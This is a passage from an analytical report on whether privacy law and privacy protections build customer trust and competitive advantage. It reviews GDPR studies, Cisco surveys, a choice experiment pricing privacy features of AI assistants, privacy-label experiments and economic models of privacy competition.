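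The label experiment and the German study measured different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. In a label experiment, researchers show participants a clear summary. People in Germany in 2018 had the law's full protection but mostly encountered it through long privacy notices and consent requests, and no firm had to display a label. Most plausibly, clear information can raise trust in a particular shop, but passing a statute does not by itself give customers that information.

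Trust in firms that use AI was already low in 2023. Cisco's *Privacy as an Enabler of Customer Trust* (2024) found that 62% of consumers surveyed that year were concerned about how organisations use AI, and 60% said they had already lost trust in organisations over it. Most of the 12 countries surveyed had national privacy laws at the time. Trust might have been lower without those laws, but they had clearly not prevented the loss. The figures may be dated, since the share of consumers who regularly used generative AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 23% in 2024.

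### Whether people used services differently

If the GDPR had made people more comfortable online, one would expect them to visit European websites at least as often as before. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024) measured visits to 6,387 popular websites in 11 EU countries, Switzerland and the US from July 2017 to December 2019. It used generalised synthetic control, a method that estimates how much traffic each affected site would have had without the law, based on changes in traffic the law did not affect (here, visits by non-EU users to non-EU sites).

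Weekly visits were 4.88% lower than that estimate after three months and 10.02% lower after 18 months. The researchers then looked separately at the number of visitors and how often each one came.

| Effect of the GDPR on the average website | After 3 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly visits | −4.88% | −10.02% |
| Unique visitors | −0.77% | −6.61% |
| Visits per unique visitor | −1.62% | −0.59% |

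After 18 months, websites had fewer visits on average, mainly because fewer people came. Those who stayed visited almost as often as before. About 55% of websites had significantly fewer visits, while 24% had significantly more. The smallest tenth of sites lost 21.49% of their weekly visits and the largest tenth lost 9.04%.

The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that annoying consent requests caused the losses. People would have been most annoyed when the requests first appeared and then got used to them, but the losses kept growing. The share of visitors who left at once did not change, and traffic did not drop when sites introduced their banners. The researchers favour two other explanations. Websites may have become worse at finding new visitors because the law restricted the data they used to target advertising, or the law and the news about fines may have reminded people how much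 data websites collect.

Neither explanation supports the claim that privacy law builds trust. If people stayed away because no advertisement reached them, their feelings about privacy made no difference. The other explanation, that the law made people warier, is consistent with the deeper losses during the first wave of enforcement. Enforcement is supposed to build trust by showing that misuse has consequences, but each fine also publicizes a company's misuse of data. Some of the 24% of sites that gained visits may have done so because people trusted them, but the data don't show why visitors moved.

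Traffic is also hard to measure under the GDPR, because the law restricts the measuring tools. In the Marketing Science Institute's *How the GDPR Impacted Firms’ Online Visibility and Revenues*, a researcher named Johnson describes a separate study, based on Adobe data, in which recorded traffic fell by 12%. Some of the missing visitors may still have come but refused to let the site share their data with Adobe. The drop in recorded visits is therefore an upper limit on the drop in real visits wherever the counting tool needs consent.

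### Who refused tracking

Refusals of consent are also evidence of whether customers trust a service. Aridor, Che and Salz (2022), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, compared major European countries with countries outside the GDPR, before and after May 2018, using records from a firm that works for many of the world's largest online travel agencies. The firm predicts which visitors to an agency's site will not buy and shows them rival agencies' advertisements. It recognises visitors by cookies, small files in their browsers, so a visitor who refuses consent disappears from its records.

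The number of cookies the firm saw fell by about 12.5%, so many people evidently value privacy enough to refuse tracking when given the choice. But the remaining visitors were easier to follow. Trackability, defined as the share of visitors whose identifier appears repeatedly over a given period, rose by 8%.

One explanation is that the people who refused consent were already clearing their cookies. Suppose 100 people visit a travel site, and five of them visit three times, clearing their cookies after each visit. The firm counts 110 visitors because it records those five people as 15. If the five now refuse consent, the firm counts 95 visitors, a fall of 14%, although only 5% of the people refused. The remaining records are also more accurate because they no longer include the false one-time visitors. The other explanation is that people who rarely use a site trust it less and are more likely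 to refuse, which leaves mostly regular visitors.

Both explanations probably played a part. If every missing cookie had belonged to a false one-time visitor, trackability would have risen by about 14% instead of 8%, so some people the firm could previously follow must have left too. But advertising revenue supports the first explanation more. Advertisers began to bid more for each remaining visitor, which is consistent with cleaner records, because these make it easier to tell which advertisement led to a purchase. The firm's overall loss of advertising revenue was not statistically significant, and its predictions of who would buy did not get significantly worse.

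This makes it hard to read consent rates as a measure of trust. Under the first explanation, the GDPR gave people who already distrusted tracking an easier way to avoid it, without necessarily changing anyone's opinion of the travel site. The people who accepted tracking became more visible to advertisers because others had changed how they avoided it, whether or not anyone's trust had grown.

### A telecom firm that asked more clearly

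*Consumer Consent and Firm Targeting After GDPR* (Godinho de Matos and Adjerid, 2022) provides the evidence most favourable to the trust argument. In its experiment, a large telecommunications company operating in Europe asked customers for GDPR-compliant consent to use their data. Customers allowed more types of data and more uses than before, but generally continued to refuse the more sensitive uses. After they gave the new permissions, the company's sales rose and its marketing became more effective.

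This result is encouraging for a firm deciding how generously to comply, because a company that asks clearly can end up with more usable data than one that says as little as possible. But it is weaker evidence about trust. The sales came from marketing that the new permissions let the company send and target better, which would have worked even if customers' opinion of the company had stayed the same. These customers already had a contract with the company, which already held their names, addresses and call records, so a new AI vendor asking strangers for data can't count on the same response.

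The experiment also varied how one company asked for consent, not whether a law existed. The company could have asked just as clearly before the GDPR took effect in 2018. At most, the law forced it to find out that customers would agree.

### Why sharing more data is not trusting more

People share data for many reasons besides trust. The applicant in Augsburg uploads her CV because she wants the job, and the Munich employer accepts applications only through its careers page. She may upload it even if she suspects that the ranking tool will keep it for years. Someone who needs a service with no real competitor will also hand over the data it demands, whatever she expects to happen to it. And someone may trust a firm completely but share nothing because she gets nothing in return.

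Bauer, Keusch and Kreuter (2019), in *Trust and cooperative behavior*, ran an experiment that measured whether people expected an organisation to treat their data properly and whether they decided to share it. They found no relationship between the two. One experiment can't settle the matter, and the researchers say the result has several possible explanations. But it does mean that a company can't infer a rise in trust from a rise in data sharing without also asking people whether they trust it.

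In Cisco's 2024 consumer survey, 84% of generative AI users were concerned that the data they entered could be shared with others. Yet 37% had entered health information, 36% information about their work, and between 24% and 29% details such as their finances, account numbers, or religion and ethnicity. A company therefore can't infer that users trust it from the data they enter alone.

Confusing trust with data sharing matters for policy because many of the available measures record sharing. If consent rises after a privacy law takes effect, the cause may be greater trust, a clearer question, a design that makes refusing tiresome, or a service that people can't do without. Of these, only greater trust is the benefit that the law's defenders claim, and regulators try to stop designs that make refusing tiresome.

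### What privacy staff say about their customers

Cisco's *A Shifting Paradigm* (2026) found that 87% of the same privacy staff who reported on the cost of data localisation agreed that strong privacy laws make their customers more comfortable with AI applications. The report concludes that compliance, once a burden, is now a competitive advantage.

Of these staff, 95% said that privacy spending had built customers' loyalty and trust, and 97% said that their efforts to be transparent with customers were working. Agreement was about as high on localisation. However, the staff were describing customers' feelings secondhand, and their own budgets are easier to defend if customers care about privacy law.

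Many of the firms that reported a gain in customer trust can't know that they had one. When Cisco asked how firms measure the value of privacy spending, only 53% said they use indicators of customer sentiment or trust, such as surveys or feedback. Even if all of those firms reported a gain in trust, at least 42% of all respondents reported one without measuring it this way.

Cisco's 2024 consumer survey gives some idea of what customers would have said. In it, 59% said strong privacy laws made them more comfortable sharing information in AI applications, and 62% said the same of strong AI laws. The 28-point gap between staff and consumers is not exact, because the surveys took place more than a year apart and used slightly different questions. Some of the staff also work for firms that sell to other businesses, which may care more about the law than the general public does. Still, 59% is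 a better estimate of how consumers feel than the staff figure of 87%, because it comes from consumers.

This finding also relies on what people say a law does for them. Few of them could know how comfortable they would have been without the law, and people can easily say that strong laws reassure them. The German study instead asked people about their trust before and after the law, and did not find an increase.

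Another result from the 2026 survey also weakens the 87% figure. When asked for the most effective way for a firm to build customers' trust in how it handles data, 46% of respondents chose giving clear information about what data it collects and how it uses that data. Only 18% chose showing that it complies with privacy laws. Another 16% chose not selling data for advertising, 14% chose avoiding breaches, and 6% chose letting customers adjust their settings.

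Cisco's 2024 report compared surveys of consumers and firms on what builds trust. Consumers put clear information first (37%) and not having their data sold second (24%), while firms put legal compliance first (25%) and avoiding breaches second (23%). Privacy staff have since moved towards the consumers' view.

The law still matters despite these answers, because the GDPR itself requires clear information. A firm that explains plainly what it does with a CV is complying with that requirement, whether or not it mentions the GDPR. But if customers respond to the explanation and not to a claim of compliance, the ranking vendor would do better to rewrite its notice to applicants than to put "GDPR compliant" on its website. It could also give the same explanation in a state with no privacy statute.

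### Has business support for privacy law fallen?

Cisco's reports seem to show a sudden loss of enthusiasm for privacy laws among the firms that must follow them.

| Edition | Respondents | What Cisco reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,600 | Privacy laws have had a positive impact on the respondent's organisation | 80% |
| 2025 | More than 2,600 | The same | 86% |
| 2026 | More than 5,200 | Respondents "generally" see the impacts of compliance as positive | 72% |

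The first two figures are comparable. In the 2024 edition, 14% of respondents were neutral and 6% reported a negative impact, so the question clearly asked for an overall judgment. Cisco (2025) reported the rise to 86% as support for privacy legislation.

The 72% is very probably the average share of respondents who ticked each benefit of complying, not the share who approve of privacy laws. The 2026 report prints it beside a list of benefits that firms gained apart from avoiding fines: classifying risk (75%), identifying the business purpose for using data (72%), identifying the legal basis for using it (72%) and cataloguing data (70%). These four figures average 72.25%. A respondent who thought the laws were excellent but had catalogued his data years earlier would lower the average.

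Cisco's press release for the 2026 edition describes the 72% as respondents who are "generally positive about data privacy laws", which makes the figure sound like an answer to the old question. The sample also nearly doubled, which Cisco says could cause minor differences between years, and Saudi Arabia replaced Australia among the countries surveyed.

The apparent 14-point fall in business approval of privacy law in a year comes from comparing answers to two different questions. Only 1% of the 2026 respondents said that compliance had brought them no benefit, which makes a collapse in support unlikely.

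## What customers will give up for a more private AI service

A firm that hopes to earn back its compliance costs needs to know whether customers would pay more, accept a weaker product or spend time in a settings menu to get better privacy. Surveys that ask whether strong privacy laws reassure people don't measure this, because respondents give up nothing by saying yes. Economists measure how much more customers would pay as willingness to pay, the price increase that would exactly offset a feature's appeal. For AI assistants, the most detailed estimates come from hypothetical choices. Evidence about real purchases is older and mostly concerns online shops and phone apps.

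### How a choice experiment produces a price

Few people could say offhand what privacy is worth to them in dollars. A discrete-choice experiment gives them the easier task of choosing among products that differ in price and features. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) describes the method as assuming that people pick the option they value most. Researchers can't see that value, but with enough choices they can estimate how much each feature adds to it.

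Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, ran such an experiment in June 2026 with 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each made six choices between two invented subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in their monthly price and in whether people review the conversations, whether the firm trains its model on them and whether answers contain sponsored content. The analysis gives each plan a score, *V*:

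*V* = *r* × Review + *t* × Training + *s* × Sponsored + *c* × Price

Review is 1 if people read the conversations and 0 if they don't, and Training and Sponsored work the same way. The coefficients *r*, *t*, *s* and *c* measure how far each item moves a plan's appeal, and here all four are negative. Choices also depend on things the score leaves out, such as a misread description, so the model adds a random amount to each plan's score. Under a standard assumption about how that amount varies, the probability of choosing plan A over plan B is:

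*P*(A) = exp(*V*A) / (exp(*V*A) + exp(*V*B))

This is the conditional logit model, and researchers look for the coefficients that best fit the choices people made. The coefficients can also be used to calculate willingness to pay. Adding human review changes *V* by *r*, and raising the price by *W* dollars changes it by *c* × *W*. The two changes are equal when *W* = *r* / *c*, so that is the willingness to pay to avoid human review. Zou's published effects imply that *c* is about −0.041 per dollar and *r* is about −0.46, which gives $11.20 a month.

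Respondents valued a plan without sponsored answers at $6.46 and one without training on their conversations at $2.97. An assistant that doesn't let people read conversations can charge $10 more a month than an otherwise identical one and still keep the average respondent. If its only advantage is that it doesn't train on conversations, it would lose that respondent by charging $5 more.

The average hides a lot of variation. The same coefficients give the share of choices that would go to the plan with each protection, against an otherwise identical plan without it:

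| Protection | Monthly value | Share at the same price | At $5 more | At $10 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | 61% | 56% | 51% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 57% | 52% | 46% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 53% | 48% | 43% |

When the more private plan costs nothing extra, 47% of choices still go to the plan that trains on conversations. The average respondent would not pay a $5 premium for privacy, but adding one shifts only about five choices in a hundred. A firm charging that premium could therefore keep nearly half the market.

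### How far to believe the prices

Some results suggest that respondents thought about their answers. When the imagined task went from non-sensitive to highly sensitive, the value they placed on avoiding human review rose from $9.45 to $15.24 a month, and the value of avoiding training on their data rose from $2.42 to $4.35. The value of avoiding sponsored answers stayed flat, as one would expect, since a sensitive task doesn't make an advertisement worse. The most concerned users would pay more than $15 to avoid human review and nearly $7 to avoid training.

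The dollar amounts are harder to believe. Extrapolated to a $20 premium, the formula still predicts that 41% of choices would go to the plan without human review. The three protections together come to $20.63 a month. People who had to pay would probably react more strongly to price. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of the method, reports that hypothetical willingness to pay is generally higher than actual willingness to pay. The order of the three values is therefore more reliable than their size.

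The estimates also leave out everyone who chose neither plan, so they show which of two plans people choose when they take one, but not how many people would subscribe. A firm therefore can't estimate its revenue by multiplying $11.20 by its number of free users.

Zou's respondents came from Prolific, an online panel whose members take surveys for pay, and they seem unusually keen on AI. Of these respondents, 77% had used Gemini in the past month and 34% had used Claude. *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found in February 2026 that 24% of American adults used Gemini and 6% used Claude. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that 49% used any chatbot, so about half of chatbot users used Gemini and one in eight used Claude. The four months between the surveys can't plausibly explain gaps that large. Zou weighted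 the sample by age and education, which doesn't correct for enthusiasm.

Zou works for Profound, which helps brands measure and influence what AI assistants say about them, according to Fortune's *As AI threatens search, Profound raises $96 million* (2026). Profound presents the study as its own in *Platform choice, privacy, and task allocation in the consumer AI assistant market*. The company gains from marketers' interest in AI assistants, but it has no obvious reason to overstate how much customers value one privacy feature relative to another.

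Customers may have put avoiding human review so far ahead of avoiding training partly because they can often avoid training for free. Most chatbots train on conversations unless the user opts out, so a careful user has little reason to pay for a protection she can get by changing a setting. Few people would expect a similar setting for human review. Zou prefers a simpler explanation, that people mind a contractor, an employer or an official reading their words more than they mind a model learning from them. Regulators have focused mostly on training, as the Italian and Irish cases showed.

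### Concern, knowledge and action

The same respondents had done much less to protect their privacy than their choices suggest. More than 80% were concerned about how firms use their conversations, but about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Researchers call this gap between what people say and what they do the privacy paradox.

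Zou counted how many of five protective measures each person had taken: using temporary chats, deleting their history, changing the memory settings, using the assistant while signed out, and paying for a plan for privacy reasons. With other factors held constant, people who knew their assistant's training policy had taken 0.34 more measures than people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more measures.

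Concern is a poor guide to who acts because four in five respondents rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5, so most of those who act and most of those who don't give similar answers. Knowledge of training practices divides respondents more evenly, roughly 40 to 60. People also need that knowledge to act, since someone who doesn't know that her assistant trains on her chats has no reason to look for the setting that turns this off. Concern was about the same at every age, but the oldest users were half as likely as the youngest to know about training practices, and older users took fewer protective measures.

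The figures don't fully support Zou's conclusion that privacy behaviour is a problem of information and not of preferences. Moving from the least concerned answer to the most concerned is associated with 0.67 more measures, twice the difference associated with knowledge. The t-statistics, which show how clearly each link stands out from chance, are nearly equal, at 6.1 for knowledge and 5.8 for concern. Some of the link with knowledge probably also runs the other way, because people who open the settings to stop the training learn the policy there. All the factors together explain only 18% of the variation in what people did.

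There is good evidence that many people don't know what can happen to their chatbot conversations. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 found that 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and only 25% knew that law enforcement could subpoena their chats. After learning about the training, 58% were uncomfortable with it. DuckDuckGo offers a private AI chat service, so it benefits from this concern, but its estimate of how many people don't know is close to Zou's.

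### Which assistants people trust

People who can't inspect how an assistant handles data judge it by other signs, such as popularity. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*. Fourteen gave popularity as the main reason they had chosen a tool, and ten of those also took it as a sign of better security and privacy. One reasoned that ChatGPT was so big that any problem he had would be everybody's problem. Privacy information rarely affected the choice, because people found it incomplete or did not believe it. The sample is too small to show how common it is to judge privacy by popularity, but the habit explains how someone can care about privacy and never read a privacy page.

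Zou asked respondents to rank the providers they trusted. Of the 592 who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher, and of the 535 who ranked both Claude and Gemini, 66% did. In the same kind of comparison, 60% put ChatGPT above Gemini and 61% put it above Copilot. Familiar brands had an advantage among people who had never used them. Among non-users who knew of each provider, 54% put ChatGPT in their three most trusted, 60% put Gemini there, and 41% put Claude there. Among Claude's own users, 76% put it in their top three.

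Zou reads the jump from 41% to 76% as trust that a product earned through use, but acknowledges that people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it, and that a single survey can't separate the two explanations. Rankings also depend heavily on who is asked, as two YouGov results show, though neither measures trust. Among current and former users, a YouGov survey from March to July 2026 gave Claude the highest satisfaction score, 56.2 against Gemini's 46.5, according to TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*. Among all users of generative AI, YouGov's *US AI brand rankings report 2026* (2026) put ChatGPT first for its effect on people's lives, with 35.3 to Claude's 14.0.

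Customers' trust in a service also only loosely matches how it handles data. *Forget ChatGPT and Gemini*, in Tom's Guide, reports a ranking of nine chatbots by how they collect and share data, with the French assistant Le Chat first, ChatGPT second, Claude fourth and Gemini eighth. Zou's respondents also placed Gemini below ChatGPT and Claude, but they placed Claude above ChatGPT. Le Chat was not among the eight assistants in Zou's main comparison of awareness and use. If customers can't see which service handles data best, a firm that improves its practices may get no reward for it.

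### A label that people bid for

A label could solve this problem if people believed it and would pay for it. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* with 610 people and real money. Participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins or let an AI system personalise it, which raised its value to 35 coins (50 coins were worth $1). Personalisation required handing over personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and raise a later price by 30 coins.

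Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, and others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. A comparison group also handed over data, but instead of a leak they faced a random surcharge of the same size with the same odds. When people knew the exact odds, about half chose personalisation whether the threat was a leak or a surcharge. Vague odds made people less likely to choose it only when the threat was a leak. With vague odds, 56% chose personalisation under the threat of a surcharge, 42% when a leak would expose data about their preferences, and 34% when it would expose their age, gender and income.

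Participants then bid for a label that would remove the risk in a second round. The computer drew a random price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Because the bid affects only whether a person buys, not the price, she does best by bidding exactly what the label is worth to her.

In theory, people who had avoided personalisation should bid 15 coins for the label, the gain from moving to the better basket. People who had used it anyway should bid less, because the label saves them only the expected loss from a leak. At 30% odds that is 9 coins, plus whatever they would pay to avoid the unpleasantness of a leak. In practice, users bid 17.7 coins on average and non-users 13.6, so users bid more than they could earn from the label.

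Erlei and colleagues take this as a sign that people will pay for verified privacy. But bids were about as high in the comparison group, which faced no risk of a leak, so people were mostly paying for certainty. The theoretical bid of 15 coins was also the middle of the permitted range, roughly where the average would fall if many participants bid without calculating. Better evidence of demand for privacy came after the computer revealed who had been unlucky. People whose data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins, while people who had drawn the surcharge barely changed theirs.

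The amounts were also tiny, since 17.7 coins is 35 cents. The number of customers may matter more to a firm. In the second round, 80% of the people who had bought the label used personalisation, against 43% of those who had not. Some of that gap is because people who wanted personalisation bid more, but a label that attracts hesitant customers can pay for itself even if nobody pays extra for it.

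### What people did with real purchases

*The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) is the classic test of whether people pay for privacy. Shoppers in Pittsburgh received $45 to buy a pack of batteries and a sex toy, each about $15, from real websites with their own credit cards, and they kept the change. One group saw search results with prices only. Another saw a row of green boxes that rated each site's privacy, and a third saw the same boxes labeled as ratings of access for people with impaired sight.

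In one study, shoppers who saw privacy ratings paid about 60 cents, or 4%, more per item. Shoppers who saw only prices mostly bought from the cheapest site, and 83% did so when buying batteries. Boxes rating accessibility instead of privacy changed almost nothing, so people were responding to the meaning of the rating and not to an attractive icon. In the final version of the study, 47.4% of shoppers who saw privacy ratings bought batteries from the most private site, compared with 5.6% of those who did not, according to INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011).

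The experiment was designed to test whether people would pay anything extra for privacy, and it can't show how much they would pay. The most private site charged at most about 10% more than the cheapest. Each group had only 16 people, and the researchers had screened out those who saw little risk in shopping online. The cheapest site was also at the top of the list, so some shoppers may have simply clicked the first result.

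A much larger test began in December 2020, when Apple started requiring every app in its store to show a standard label of the data it collects. Bian, Ma and Tang (2023), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, compared each iPhone app with its Android version, which had no such label at the time. After the labels appeared, weekly downloads of the average iPhone app fell by 14% relative to the Android version, and revenue from users fell by 15%. The effect was 2.2 times as large for apps that tracked people as for apps that didn't.

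This is good evidence that labels can change behaviour, because millions of people were choosing real apps. It is less encouraging for a firm that hopes to profit from good privacy. The quarter of apps that collected the least data had no significant fall in downloads, but this does not show that they gained customers. Popular, established apps lost less than others, probably because users had no close substitute. The labels also had less effect in countries with strong privacy law and enforcement. Bian and colleagues presume that people there already felt protected. If so, strict law would make a label less valuable to the firm that displays it.

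The evidence on the other side comes from a field experiment that offered digital wallets to thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Athey, Catalini and Tucker first published the results in 2017, and the current version is *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026). Students who said they cared about privacy gave up their own and their friends' privacy for small rewards. The order in which the wallets appeared also affected which one they took. More information about the trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to their stated preferences.

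### Why stated and actual choices differ

The MIT result seriously weakens the view that people only lack information. It fits the results on shoppers and apps if the form of the information matters. Pittsburgh shoppers saw a simple rating next to each price when they were buying, and the private option cost a few cents more. A student who reads an explanation of privacy trade-offs still has to apply it to the available wallets, and it is easier to pick the first one on the list.

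Zou's respondents had an even easier choice, because every plan stated who would read the conversations and they had no reason to doubt it. Someone choosing a real assistant usually sees a brand, a price and some examples of what it can do, and would have to search to find out who can read their conversations. A choice experiment therefore measures what people want when privacy is as visible as price, which is rare in real markets.

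Choosing privacy also means giving up something now, while the harm from a leak is distant and may never happen. Cisco's consumer survey found that people worried about privacy still typed in sensitive details. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found the same among 300 American ChatGPT users. Although 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT. The same people said they would refuse to give a chatbot access to their email or search history even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. But that offer was hypothetical, so they gave up nothing by refusing it, whereas someone who keeps a worrying symptom private gives up an immediate answer.

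Doubt about whether privacy protection works also keeps people from seeking it. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), four students opted out of letting a chatbot train on their content, but one of them was not confident that this would stop the use of what she had shared. Five others left training on, including one who had meant to opt out but changed her mind after reading the explanation in the pop-up window, which resembled ChatGPT's. People who doubt a privacy promise may pay little for it even if they care a lot about privacy.

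### What a label must guarantee

A privacy label can't change customers' choices unless it covers what they worry about. By Zou's estimates, they worry mainly about who can read their conversations, but existing app labels give little information about this. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) reviews research showing that the labels answer only a minority of users' real questions and, in particular, omit who receives shared data and who can access it. Tran and colleagues found that three safeguards made sharing chats more acceptable: asking for consent, making the chats anonymous and removing identifying details. They detected no difference in acceptability between sharing with a hospital and sharing with a technology company.

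The label must also be accurate, and current ones often aren't. Studies in the same review found that privacy policies often describe more data collection than the labels do, that some apps labelled as collecting nothing contain tracking software, and that an app's iPhone and Android labels frequently differ. App developers fill in these labels themselves, but the interviewees in Cao and colleagues' study wanted independent evaluations. The label in Erlei and colleagues' experiment was perfect by design, and they treat their result as an upper limit on what a real label could achieve.

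An AI firm will struggle to guarantee "no human review" without exceptions. Its staff may need to read conversations to investigate abuse or a fault, and a court can order the firm to hand conversations over. An honest label would have to list those cases, making it longer and less attractive than a competitor's vague promise of privacy. It would also have to appear where people compare services, because customers would find a label buried in menus only after they had chosen.

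Independent checks would also be a fixed cost. Suppose, for illustration, that an annual audit of the promise cost $100,000. A service with 1,000 subscribers would need $8.33 a month from each to pay for it, which is most of the $11.20 that people said the protection was worth and probably more than they would actually pay. A service with 100,000 subscribers would need about eight cents a month from each.

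## When privacy compliance gives a firm an advantage over its rivals

Privacy compliance can give a firm an advantage only if the firm differs from its rivals in some way. A Munich employer choosing between three ranking tools cannot distinguish them by whether their vendors follow the GDPR, because all three have to. If compliance costs each vendor the same amount per customer, all three can raise their prices by that amount and none gains on the others. A firm may gain an advantage by complying more cheaply or sooner, offering better proof, doing more than the law requires, or making better use of the records it had to organise to comply. Rivals can copy most of these, so the advantage may not last.

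### Two firms with equal privacy

Casadesus-Masanell and Hervas-Drane (2015), in *Competing with Privacy*, model two firms that offer the same online service. Each firm first decides how much of its customers' information to disclose, for example by letting advertisers target them, and then sets a price. Customers see both before they choose a firm and decide how much to tell it. A customer's benefit is:

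*u* = *v* × *y* × (1 − *y* − *d*) − *p*

Here *v* is how much she values the service, *y* is how much information she provides, *d* is how much of it the firm discloses and *p* is the price. Providing information makes the service more useful up to a point, and disclosure makes it less useful. Her best choice is *y* = (1 − *d*) / 2, so people tell a firm less when it discloses more. The firm earns *p* + *d* × *y* from each customer, and it can set a negative price, paying people to join.

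The firms can make a profit only if they choose different values of *d*, because otherwise customers compare only prices and the firms undercut each other until neither makes a profit. Which firm earns more depends on how much customers value the service and how much the customers differ from one another. The table applies the model's formulas to three invented groups of customers.

| Customers' valuations (*v*) | Disclosure: more private firm, rival | Price: more private firm, rival | Profit per 1,000 customers in the market: more private firm, rival |
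|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.23, 0.43 | −0.08, −0.11 | 3.7, 6.7 |
| 0.9 to 1.3 | 0, 0.24 | 0.03, −0.08 | 20.7, 3.9 |
| 1.5 to 1.7 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Customers with low valuations would pay little for the service, so their data is worth more to a firm than their money. The less private firm can use much of its data income to subsidize customers and still earn nearly twice as much as its rival. When valuations range from 0.9 to 1.3, disclosure bothers customers more, and enough of them pay to avoid it that the private firm earns five times as much as its rival. When everyone values the service highly and almost equally, neither firm discloses anything, and competition drives both prices to zero. Strong demand for privacy therefore isn't enough to make privacy profitable. The private firm profits when some customers mind disclosure much more than others, because its rival then does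 better by serving those who mind least.

More competition doesn't reliably bring more privacy. If customers' valuations are low and become more alike, firms cut prices to compete and disclose more customer data to make up for the lost revenue.

The model assumes that customers know exactly what each firm does with their data and that firms keep their promises. Zou's survey found that most users of AI assistants didn't know whether theirs trained on their conversations. Each firm in the model also sells only one version of its service, but an AI company can sell several. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements for American users on ChatGPT's free plan and cheapest paid plan, but kept its more expensive plans ad-free. A company that offers both versions leaves less room for a rival whose main selling point is privacy.

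### Complying more cheaply

A firm that spends less per customer on compliance can charge less or keep the difference. The simplest source of this advantage is size, because a large firm spreads its fixed compliance costs over more customers. The advantage lasts as long as the difference in size does, unless lawmakers reduce the advantage. The EU tried to do this by letting smaller firms simplify their technical documentation.

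Large firms may also find it easier to change how they work. Computing's *Regulation has made EU firms less data-hungry* reports an earlier estimate from Demirer and colleagues' cloud computing study that the GDPR made storing data about 20% more expensive on average. The increase was smaller for large companies that relied more on computing than on data. Martin and von Grafenstein object to the later estimate because the law covers computing as well as storage, and their objection applies to this one too.

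Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2011), in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure*, show how a consent rule can favour a large general firm even if compliance costs firms nothing. In their model, a general website covers all of a reader's interests, and a specialist could enter the market and cover some of them better. Each site that uses a reader's data must ask for her consent, which takes some of her time and annoys her. This burden is the same for every site, however little data the site takes.

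Suppose a general site covers all of a reader's interests, and a specialist site could enter the market and cover 30% of them better. The general site, when it has no rival, earns $10 per reader from advertising that uses data and $6 from advertising that doesn't. The specialist would earn 30% of those amounts, $3 or $1.80, and needs $2 per reader to recover its start-up costs. Without a consent rule, it enters and uses data. With a consent rule, the reader has to agree first, and agreeing bothers her as much as losing $1. The specialist's better coverage is worth only 60 cents to her, so she would refuse, and the specialist stays out because it could earn only $1.80. The general site is worth far more than $1 to her, so she accepts its request. It then earns $10 from her instead of the $7 it would have earned with the specialist in the market, even though it hasn't improved its privacy.

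The model assumes that readers don't mind how sites use their data, apart from the trouble of consenting. The effect is also weaker if the specialist charges for its service, because it can cut its price to make up for that trouble. Campbell and colleagues suggest making consent easier with standardised forms or a single consent that covers every firm, though they see practical obstacles to the single consent.

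The Texas ranking vendor faces a similar obstacle when it sells to employers, because an employer's lawyers must review each new supplier's contract and security, however small the purchase. A large software company that already runs the employer's payroll can avoid that review by adding a ranking tool to its existing contract.

### Who gained when the GDPR began to apply

Most websites rely on other companies for advertising, traffic counts or video, and outsiders can see which ones because the visitor's browser contacts each of them. This makes websites a good place to look for firms that gain from privacy rules. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular sites during 2018 through a connection that made them appear to be in France. One week after the GDPR began to apply, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen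 about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

Sites mostly kept the largest suppliers. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' market shares. A market split equally among four firms scores 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose 17%, from 146 to 171. By the end of 2018, the index and the number of suppliers had returned to about their old levels overall, but the advertising market was still 6.3% more concentrated than before.

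In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 sites from a year before the GDPR applied to six months after, and found that the concentration index rose by only 1.7%. The two results are closer than the percentages suggest, since the index rose by 16 points here compared with 25 in the other study. It started much higher in Peukert and colleagues' study, at about 951, because they combined all of each company's services, which gave Google 29.7% of the market. Their main data also came from scans made in California, where sites may have changed less.

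Google's share rose by about 0.3 percentage points, although the number of sites using its services fell by about 2.4%. In advertising, Google lost about 4% of its sites, while the average competitor lost nearly 5%.

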